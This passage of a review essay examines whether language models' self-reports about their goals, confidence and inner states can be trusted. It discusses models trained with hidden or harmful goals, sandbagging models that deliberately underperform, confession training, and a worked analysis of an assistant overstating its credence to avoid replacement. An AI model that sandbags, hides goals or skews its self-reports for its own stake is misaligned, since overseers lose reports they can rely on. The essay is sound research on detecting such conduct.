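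The adapter also produces many false reports. A model with none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on tends to describe one of them anyway. The reports also depend on which behaviours were common in the adapter's training. When that training included many models with harmless behaviours, such as acting as a safety-minded medical expert, AuditBench models with harmful behaviours described them less often, with the average rate falling from 40.5% to 25.6%.

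Researchers can therefore learn little from a report unless they know how often models make it falsely. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on tests than they could. These models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, but similar models that don't sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. Such a response is about twice as likely from a model that sandbags, so one response would raise a researcher's credence that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

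*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses an add-on to give a model a second, honest persona, which stays inactive during normal use and can report what the model has done. On a Llama version of the reward-exploiting model, the persona detected misbehaviour with 96% accuracy, compared with 0% without it. It often explained the misbehaviour by naming fictional reward-model flaws that an outsider couldn't have discovered from the answers. But such models are trained on documents about these flaws, so the persona may partly be remembering them.

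In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. They then gave the original and trained models tasks with a hidden goal, such as booking flights only on American Airlines even though those flights cost far more, and told them to keep the goal secret. When asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model denied it, while the trained model usually admitted it.

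They scored the answers with a measure called F1. Recall is the share of hidden goals that the model admits to, precision is the share of its admissions that are true, and

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

The trained model had an F1 score of 0.98, and the original model scored 0. A model can get a fairly high F1 despite many false confessions. Half of the runs had a hidden goal, so a model that always confessed would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, without giving any information. But the trained model falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of cases. If it confessed 97 per cent of the time when it had a hidden goal, which fits an F1 of 0.98, one confession would raise a 10 per cent credence that it had a hidden goal to about 92 per cent. It also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its hidden goals, depending on the task.

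But the model could read these goals in the instructions it received at the start of each task. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will disclose a goal, not whether it can identify one it learned in training, and Li and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to trained-in goals. The model also confessed whether or not it had completed the hidden task, so it was reporting what it had been told to do rather than what its choices led to.

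Li and colleagues found that the training worked best when the admissions matched what the model believed. In one test, they used difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to say, correctly, that these answers were false removed most of the effect. Training it to say that they were true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach honesty by rewarding true reports, because a model that is confidently wrong about its goal would learn to say something it doesn't believe.

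### How planted goals differ from ordinary ones

A planted goal is a valid standard for scoring self-reports only if the model learned the goal the researchers intended. It may have learned something else, like the video-game agent that ignored the coin. For instance, examples of cautious investments might teach a model to be cautious, or just to choose the option with the smaller numbers. Plunkett and colleagues guarded against this by comparing reports with the weights behind the model's actual choices, not with the weights they had tried to plant. AuditBench and the introspection-adapter study compare reports with the behaviour the researchers intended, so a model that learned something slightly different and described it correctly could get a lower score.

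Planted goals also tend to be unusually distinct. Researchers train them in with thousands of consistent examples, often after the rest of training. Ordinary training shapes a model's goals through a huge variety of data, and its effects are probably more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

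A model organism is a model that researchers give a known flaw so that they can study it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes tests for whether the planted behaviour is realistic. If it is, a program that tries to tell the altered model's reasoning from the original's should be right only half the time, no better than guessing. The difference between the two models' internal activity should also contain no words that reveal the planted behaviour.

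Self-reports may also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour, as the higher confession rates of AuditBench's document-trained models suggest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) plants the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes, in several ways. Some models learn the quirk during their main training, and others learn it afterwards, with or without unrelated data. The paper finds that how well researchers can interpret the resulting models depends strongly on the method used.

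Shenoy and colleagues tested whether models would report a behaviour they already had when adapter training began, which is closer to an ordinary goal. The adapter might have learned to treat such a behaviour as normal and leave it out. When the researchers planted two AuditBench behaviours after training the adapter, models described them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were there from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%. Those rates are still higher than the 0% without an adapter, but these behaviours were also planted and quite distinct.

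Many planted goals also belong to a role. The model makes choices as Macbeth or, in AuditBench, as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, whose name it receives at the start of each conversation. The name may help the model retrieve what it learned about that role. An ordinary assistant has no such label for the goals it picked up in training, and its training data includes a lot of text about what AI assistants are supposed to want. Its answers may reflect that text more than its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that when nobody has planted the behaviour, models' answers about themselves describe other models almost as well as they describe the models that gave them.

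## Do stated preferences and stated confidence match what models do?

When nobody has planted a goal in a model, researchers have no record of the correct answers to questions about its goals, so they have to measure what it tends to choose and compare that with what it says. Models' stated preferences are surprisingly consistent with one another, but they often predict behaviour poorly. How well they predict it depends on which behaviour researchers look at and how they ask about it.

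### Consistent answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing each pair from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B".

A model might favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent under this method, even though each answer looks decisive on its own.

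The researchers then looked for a scale of utilities that would explain each model's answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

*Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84 per cent. A model whose answers fit such a scale well answers as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

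Larger models fitted better and gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that answered at random would do this for a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But they describe their primary method as eliciting stated preferences, and a model doesn't receive the option it picks. The models' consistent answers could come from a ranking that also guides what they do, or from a consistent idea of what an assistant ought to say.

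### Questionnaires and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared what 12 models said about themselves with what they did. The models filled in questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, turning over more cards could win more points but risked a penalty. In another task, they answered moral dilemmas, then saw each one again with a user's opposing opinion.

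Research on people suggests how each trait should relate to each task. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of these went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the questionnaires had no relation to behaviour, we would expect only about 5% of the links to be significant by chance, so the questionnaires may contain some information about behaviour. But anyone who interpreted the answers as they would a person's would get the direction wrong almost half the time.

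Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores on questionnaires clearly showed which ones had received the instruction, but their sycophantic behaviour mostly didn't.

Personality traits may be too broad to predict particular behaviours. Even in people, the correlation between a trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. In their later study, Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and checked whether the combinations that strengthened a stated intention also strengthened the behaviour.

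The table gives the average correlations. The last column compares a model's behaviour with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

| Behaviour | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
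| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The specific questions were an improvement over questions about the Big Five, which predicted almost nothing even within one conversation. But when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, only honesty, apart from implicit bias, kept a substantial correlation between answers and behavior.

The collapse for sycophancy described earlier seems to come more from the models' behaviour than from their reports. Their reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between its sycophancy in the two set-ups was −0.96. The settings that made it more sycophantic in one tended to make it less sycophantic in the other, so no fixed statement about its sycophancy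 could have predicted its behaviour in both.

The implicit bias result shows that a self-report can help predict behaviour without being true. The stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Researchers who knew this could predict the behaviour quite well by reversing the report, but a user who believed the report would be misled.

A good result within one conversation also doesn't show which models to trust. Qwen 235B's average correlation, one of the highest within one conversation, fell from 0.72 to −0.14 when the researchers separated the conversations. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 0.65, was the only other model whose correlation stayed clearly above zero.

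### Comparing one model with another

Someone choosing between two assistants may want to know whether the one that calls itself more cautious really is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras grouped 100 of the questions into five traits, including guardedness and verbosity.

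The models also responded to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of three language models rated all the responses for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The people and the panel agreed fairly well about which models had more of each trait, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the models differ in ways that others can see. But the average correlation between the models' self-reports and the people's ratings was only 0.09.

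Noise in the ratings can't explain most of this gap. Contreras estimates that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. They were most reliable for guardedness, where the correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly, at 0.12, with how many words the models wrote.

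Contreras tested the same tendencies with two kinds of questions. In one, the model rated statements about what it tends to do, and in the other, it chose among four possible responses to a situation. The models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, yet their trait scores were almost identical when Contreras repeated the same questions. Asking an assistant many times whether it prefers accuracy therefore tells us little about whether it would give a compatible answer to a differently worded question.

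Contreras's results also raise a problem for Pres and colleagues' suggestion of using language models to judge whether self-descriptions are true. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to users and engages with them), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The panel and the models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. The difference between the correlations is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

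### Predicting one's own answers

Questionnaires ask about general tendencies, but researchers can also ask a model what it would do in a particular case. For example, they can ask "If someone asked you X, what would you answer?" and then ask X in a new conversation. According to *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a 2023 study found that models couldn't predict their own answers this way, while *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) found that they could learn to with training. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites *Looking Inward* as evidence that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. A test of introspection needs this comparison with an outside observer, but the result doesn't show how well a model predicts itself without such training.

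Ackerman worried that a language model can produce a plausible description of itself without self-knowledge, so he adapted tests that psychologists use with animals, which can't describe themselves but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's results on a set of earlier questions. It then receives new questions and can answer each one or pass it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model that can predict its own accuracy should keep the questions it would get right. Ackerman had tested the models on the new questions beforehand, so he knew which ones they would get right.

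A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman controlled for question length, topic and other visible signs of difficulty. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between having answered a question correctly before and keeping it never exceeded 0.3. For some models, he could also measure how evenly they spread their probabilities over the possible answers, which is a more direct sign of doubt. The correlation between this measure and delegating reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

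Some models seem to use a signal of their own confidence, though weakly, and their choices also reflect other habits. Some were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had answered every earlier question correctly, and OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves. Watching what a model does may therefore fail to reveal doubt about a goal, because a model trained to be self-reliant might refuse help however unsure it is.

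Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, requires a model to work out what it would say. He shows the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The model can't see its previous answer, so to avoid repeating it, it has to anticipate it. In a control version, he says that the answer was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes its answer in a share *b* of the control cases and a share *c* of the game cases, its score is

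*(c − b) / (1 − b)*.

For example, a model that changes 20 per cent of its answers in the control and 60 per cent in the game scores 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

Many recent models scored above zero, but they could have done so without anticipating anything, such as by choosing at random or picking an implausible option. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on these games, describes ways to tell these strategies apart. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer to a factual question, it picked the option it had originally given the second-highest probability 71% of the time, so it wasn't looking for implausible options. Its probabilities were also more concentrated in the game than before, whereas random noise would have spread them out.

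In a later summary of the study, Ackerman (2026) reports that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all these checks on both sets of questions. Success in one game didn't guarantee success in the other, and Ackerman treats predicting an answer and judging whether it is right as separate skills. An assistant might likewise predict that it will agree with a mistaken user without knowing how often it does this.

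### Asking about inner states

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without introspection, for example by using information about how assistants usually behave. Researchers can test for introspection more directly by changing something inside the network and asking the model whether it detects a change.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the experiment by Jack Lindsey that began this line of work. Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal activity. The model sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept. In 100 control trials with no added pattern, the production models Lindsey tested never made a false report.

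Later studies that Ferrara cites make this result harder to interpret. Models detect that something has changed far more reliably than they identify what changed. The added pattern can also make a model more inclined to say yes, so it might say "Yes, I notice something" without having noticed anything. Other work found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a change to the text they received.

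Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9 during conversations. For comparison, they built probes, which measure a model's internal activity along a direction that separates, say, happy responses from sad ones. When they pushed a model's activity in the happy direction, another model judged the resulting text to be happier, so the probes measure something that affects behaviour.

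Before the model received the question, the probe was only weakly related to the rating, explaining on average 2.0% of the variation even in cases with a clear positive relation. At the start of the model's answer, the figure was 13.6%. The question had changed the internal state, typically by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response changed it just as much. The rating therefore mostly reflects a state that arose after the question was asked.

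Pushing a model's internal activity along the relevant direction usually moved its ratings the expected way, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But they weren't specific. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. Models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user's state, almost as much as with their ratings of "the assistant".

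According to Martorell and Bianchi, two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include welfare assessments in which models rate their own sentiment. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, these ratings correlate at most moderately with readings from emotion probes. Anthropic took the readings after asking the models for a rating, so the ratings may match the models' state before the question even less well.

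Moods differ from goals, and larger models might do better, although Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings tracked the earlier state no better in larger models. Asking about goals could easily affect them too. For example, asking whether the assistant prefers accuracy might make accuracy more prominent for the rest of the conversation, which would fit what Kocielnik and colleagues found for sycophancy.

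### Confidence behind a constant answer

Ferrara's own study tested whether eight openly available models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could report internal changes. He altered part of a model's internal activity while it read a question from a standard test, then asked whether its computation had changed and how confident it was of the answer. In control trials he altered nothing, so that a model couldn't do well by always saying yes.

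He measured success with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the ranking score from the earlier example of accurate and flattering conversations. It is the share of pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model is 90 and 70 per cent confident in two right answers, and 80 and 60 per cent confident in two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

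None of the eight models did better than chance at reporting whether Ferrara had altered it. In his largest experiment, with two of the models and 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the AUROC was 0.5007.

One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also included in a smaller experiment with all eight models. It denied any change in every trial Ferrara could score, 94 altered and 96 unaltered, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. But its confidence in those answers averaged 0.62 in the altered trials and 0.86 in the unaltered ones, and predicted whether they were right with an AUROC of 0.647.

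The model always said that nothing had changed, so it was right in every unaltered trial and wrong in every altered one. The figure of 0.647 therefore means only that its confidence was higher in an unaltered trial than in an altered one about 65 per cent of the time. It doesn't show that the model had some idea of when it was wrong. The model was also badly calibrated, since its confidence averaged about 0.74 over all 190 trials but it was right in only 51 per cent of them.

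The drop in confidence may also have been a side effect. An alteration that disrupts a model's calculations could make it less confident in all its answers. The drop would still be a useful warning that something was wrong, but it wouldn't show that the model had detected the alteration. Researchers could check by also asking how confident it is in its answer to an unrelated question, such as a sum.

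GLM-4-9B was the only other model whose confidence did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587. Testing eight models raises the odds that at least one does well by luck. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, only the Qwen result would remain statistically significant after correcting for this. That agrees with Ferrara's view that the Qwen result is established and the GLM result is suggestive.

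It isn't clear why the other six models showed no such signal. Two of them failed to give a usable report in about four trials out of five, so there was little to measure. Mistral 7B's internal activity contained information about the alterations, since a simple classifier that Ferrara trained on it recognised them with 75% accuracy where he made them and without error in later layers. But that information didn't affect the model's answer or detectably change its confidence. Ferrara didn't train such classifiers for the remaining models, so they may have lacked the information or not used it.

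Training can teach a model to report alterations of this kind to its own activity. Ferrara trained a copy of the Qwen model to do this and tested it on new alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for noticing such changes. A model could likewise have information about its own goals that never affects its answers.

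### Confidence about facts and about goals

Many studies have tested whether models can accurately estimate how likely their factual answers are to be right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a small recent study, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The table covers the 99 questions the researchers kept. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

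| Model | Right answers | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for a constant probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 0.937 | 0.049 | 0.074 |

Both models' probabilities were clearly informative, although the figures are imprecise because the models gave only nine and eight wrong answers. The probabilities also depended on how the researchers asked. When Meyer and colleagues showed DeepSeek Flash its answer again and asked how likely it was to be right, its average confidence was only 0.78 and its Brier score rose to 0.132, worse than giving every answer the same probability. With two rewordings of this follow-up question, confidence in between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A hospital that used an assistant's advice only above that threshold would sometimes act differently depending on how the question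 was worded.

Agreement between repeated answers was a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times, and DeepSeek repeated four of its nine mistakes all three times. A model could likewise give the same wrong answer about its goal each time it is asked.

The automatic marking rejected seven correct trivia answers, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". These errors would have made the models look overconfident. Judging whether a tactful reply to a bad poem is accurate or flattering is much harder than marking trivia.

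None of the experiments on preferences, self-prediction or inner states asks a model how likely it is to have a particular goal and then grades that probability against its behaviour. Ferrara's experiment comes closest, but it asks how confident the model is about a brief change to its own activity, not about a goal. Ackerman's games test what models know about their own answers but don't ask for probabilities, and the questionnaires ask about tendencies but not how sure the model is.

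A direct test could build on the method of Mazeika and colleagues. Researchers would ask a model, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to choose one outcome over another when the two are presented in random order, then compare its estimate with how often it chooses that outcome. They could then replace the hypothetical outcomes with real tasks, such as correcting a user or agreeing with them, and word each question in several ways. An outside observer would predict the same choices, as a baseline for the model's estimates.

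Such a test might still give poor scores to a model whose self-reports are accurate, because its behaviour may vary too much. Suppose an assistant corrects mistaken users 80 per cent of the time after a questionnaire about honesty and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If it always gives "I will correct this user" a probability of 0.8, its average Brier score is 0.16 in the first situation and 0.46 in the second. If it can't tell which situation it will be in and considers them equally likely, it does best to give 0.55, which scores about 0.25 on average. That score is barely better than it would get by always giving 0.5, but 0.55 would be an accurate report from an assistant with no stable tendency in either direction.

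## What if the system gains by misreporting, or nobody knows its true goal?

A proper score gives an assistant a reason to state its actual credence only if nothing else depends on what it says. But people use these reports to make decisions. The hospital in the earlier example will use an assistant only if the assistant reports a high enough probability that it aims at accuracy. If being used would help the assistant achieve its goals, it has a reason to overstate that probability.

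### A stake in the answer

Suppose the assistant values having people think that it aims at accuracy, and that this is worth *k* to it for each unit of probability it states. Let *p* now stand for its credence and *r* for the probability it reports. Its expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), so its expected payoff is

*kr − (r − p)² − p(1 − p)*.

Raising the report slightly gains *k* per unit and costs 2(r − p) per unit. The payoff is highest where the two are equal, which is at

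*r = p + k/2*.

An assistant with a credence of 0.6 and a *k* of 0.3 therefore reports 0.75. The exaggeration raises its expected penalty by 0.0225, from 0.24 to 0.2625, but the extra 0.15 of stated probability gains it 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. Even a tiny stake shifts the report, because very small exaggerations add almost nothing to the expected Brier penalty.

If researchers knew *k*, they could subtract *k*/2 from each report. They could also discover the exaggeration from a long record of checkable statements. If *k* were 0.3, for example, only 60 per cent of the statements the assistant gave 0.75 would turn out to be true. But subtracting *k*/2 fails near the top of the scale. With the same *k*, an assistant with a credence of 0.85 and one with a credence of 0.99 both report 1. If *k* is 2 or more, the assistant reports 1 whatever it believes.

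The logarithmic score does better here. With the same *p* and *k*, the best report is about 0.67, and an assistant reports 1 only if it is certain. So different credences still lead to different reports, although all of them are too high.

Researchers could also make the Brier penalty larger. If they multiply it by 10, the best report becomes *p* + *k*/20, or 0.615 in the example. This reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, and researchers who don't know *k* can't tell how much remains.

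### Separate rewards and confessions

Another approach is to remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose an assistant is told to write and test a program but skips the tests. If a single reward covers its whole response, admitting this might lower the reward more than honesty raises it. The admission doesn't lower its reward if one reward covers the program and another covers only the honesty of a separate report.

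In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained models to write a confession after their main answer and rewarded the confession for honesty, independently of the answer. According to *Split Personality Training*, the trained models had low false negative rates, meaning they seldom failed to confess when they misbehaved.

*Split Personality Training* points out that, even with separate rewards, confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. The paper's own add-on avoids this by staying off while the model works.

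Giving the model a separate place to confess may also not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted a model to write a self-report in the same response as its answer, without training it to do so. The self-report mirrored the answer's prose, so a self-report like this adds little when the answer leaves something out.

Researchers also need to know how often models confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often ordinary models confess to faults and preferences from AuditBench that nobody had trained into them. For four of these, including self-promotion and making up citations, Llama 3.3 70B confessed when answering 17.5% to 20% of the 40 relevant questions. Two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes make up citations.

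Confessions about goals raise two further problems. First, a grader can read a log to check whether an assistant skipped the tests, but no log records the assistant's goal. Second, separate training rewards don't remove stakes outside training. If an assistant expects the hospital to replace it for confessing, and cares about being replaced, *k* is still above zero.

### Self-knowledge or the expected answer

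Suppose researchers ask an assistant how likely it is to correct the user in more than 50 of 100 conversations, and reward it for accurate answers. If it always corrects the user in more than 50, it can get a perfect score by answering "100 per cent" every time. Training could therefore teach the assistant to repeat this answer without connecting it to anything that affects its choices.

A model may give the expected answer even when it makes the model look bad. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models on the outputs of other models, some of which had planted quirks, and then asked the new models about their goals. A control model, whose teacher had no quirk, still gave a specific and alarming "confession". Its stated goals were generically about maximising engagement and data, and their details came largely from the question. A model trained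 on many stories about AI systems with secret goals may have learned what such confessions usually say.

Researchers can make a memorised answer less useful by training many copies of an assistant with different planted goals. If half the copies aim at accuracy and half at approval, copies that all report the same probability will average a Brier score of 0.25 at best, where lower is better, while copies that correctly identify their own goals can score 0. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models on half of the characters, reports about the other half also improved, so the training taught more than a list of answers.

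Li and colleagues ran another useful test by giving some of their models a false goal to report in place of the hidden one. The trained models still reported the real goal. Since both goals were in the models' instructions, this shows only that they didn't just repeat the false goal they were given.

The most direct test would be to finish the training on reports, change the assistant's goal by further training on choices alone, and then ask about its goal again. If the reports followed the new choices, a memorised answer couldn't explain them. If the reports stayed the same, researchers would know that the earlier good scores had little to do with self-knowledge.

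### Reports that change what they describe

A person who says "I'll be honest with you" may then find it harder to be dishonest. Something similar could happen to an assistant whose report stays in the conversation. Earlier answers seemed to affect behaviour in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues. Proper scores don't account for this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts can't affect outcomes, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

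Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. They call a report a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. This is their standard of honesty, since nobody can rely on a probability that stops being right once stated.

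Suppose that an assistant reports a probability *r* that it will correct the user, and that the report then shifts its behaviour a little. It corrects the user with probability

*f(r) = 0.8 + 0.25 × (r − 0.8)*.

The only fixed point is 0.8. But this is not the report with the best expected score:

| Stated probability | How often it then corrects the user | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.25 |
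| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.8375 | 0.149 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The assistant gets its best score by reporting 0.95, about 11 percentage points too high. The exaggeration makes its behaviour slightly more predictable, which improves its score more than the error worsens it.

Here the exaggeration at least makes the assistant more accurate. But an assistant that usually flatters might have a fixed point of 0.2 and the same sensitivity to its reports. Its best report would then be 0.05, after which it would correct the user only 16 per cent of the time. So rewarding an assistant for predicting its own behaviour well could strengthen a bad habit.

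Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids the problem in every case, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best report is almost never a fixed point. They also show that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error is at most the sensitivity to the report (0.25 here) times the report's distance from one half. In the example, this limit is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, which is exactly the assistant's error. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

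Some scoring rules can bring the best report for a yes-or-no question as close to a fixed point as researchers like. But these rules make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others, so an assistant trained with one might be much less accurate near one half than near two thirds. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best report and a fixed point arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no predictions that avoids this in a model with audits.

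Researchers could also repeatedly train the assistant to make each report match how it behaved after the last one, instead of rewarding it for choosing a report and its consequences together. If it first reports 0.5, it corrects the user 72.5 per cent of the time, so it next reports 0.725. It then corrects the user about 78 per cent of the time and reports 0.78, and its reports gradually approach 0.8. For a test, the simplest solution is still to ask for the report in a separate conversation.

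Even honest reports can fail to describe a goal that existed before anyone asked. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction, and a prediction of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would turn out to be accurate. An assistant's prediction of whether it will correct a user could affect its behaviour in the same way. Reports of 10 and 90 per cent would then both be honest and have the same expected Brier score of 0.09, although only the first describes a flatterer.

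People might sometimes want a system's reports to change its behaviour. Pres and colleagues suggest training models to more reliably show the good traits they already claim to have. An assistant that says it aims for accuracy could become more accurate this way. But its report would then be true because researchers had changed the assistant to fit it, so a good score wouldn't show that the assistant had known its goal beforehand.

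### Peer prediction

Sometimes researchers have no agreed answer to compare a report with. Suppose an assistant comments on users' poems, and whether each comment is frank or flattering is a matter of judgement. The researchers ask several reviewers to judge a different comment each, and want to reward them for judging honestly.

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, a method that scores a reviewer by how well their report predicts what another reviewer will say. It requires the reviewers to share the same starting beliefs and the organisers to know those beliefs.

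Suppose the assistant is equally likely to aim at accuracy or approval. A reviewer finds its comment frank 80 per cent of the time if it aims at accuracy, and 20 per cent if it aims at approval. A reviewer who finds the comment frank is then 80 per cent sure that the assistant aims at accuracy, and puts the probability that another reviewer will find it frank at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reviewer who finds the comment flattering puts that probability at 0.32.

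The organisers treat the report "frank" as a forecast that another reviewer will say "frank" with probability 0.68, and the report "flattering" as a forecast that this probability is 0.32. They then give each reviewer a Brier score based on what the other reviewer says. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who has read a frank comment expects a penalty of about 0.22 for reporting "frank" and 0.35 for reporting "flattering". Honesty is therefore the better choice, even though nobody has checked whether the comment was really frank.

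The method works only if what one reviewer sees is evidence about what another will see. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that without this dependence, a reviewer does at least as well by always giving the same report. It also notes that honesty is one of several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no reviewer can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and that reviewers can score at least as well in uninformative ones. In the example, if every reviewer always says "frank", each penalty is (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10, less than half the penalty for honesty.

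### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predict. Respondents answer the question and also predict how others will answer, so the organisers no longer need to know their starting beliefs. If a respondent gives answer *a*, their score is

*ln(xₐ / yₐ) + Σ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ)*.

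Here xⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and zⱼ is the respondent's own prediction. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer was more common than predicted. The sum, the prediction score, is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

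Suppose the assistant in fact aims at approval and many reviewers answer honestly. About 80 per cent say "flattering" and predict that 68 per cent of other reviewers will say the same. The remaining 20 per cent say "frank" and predict that only 32 per cent of other reviewers will say "flattering".

| Answer | Share who gave it | Mean prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
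| "Flattering" | 0.80 | 0.585 | +0.31 | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| "Frank" | 0.20 | 0.372 | −0.62 | −0.49 | −1.11 |

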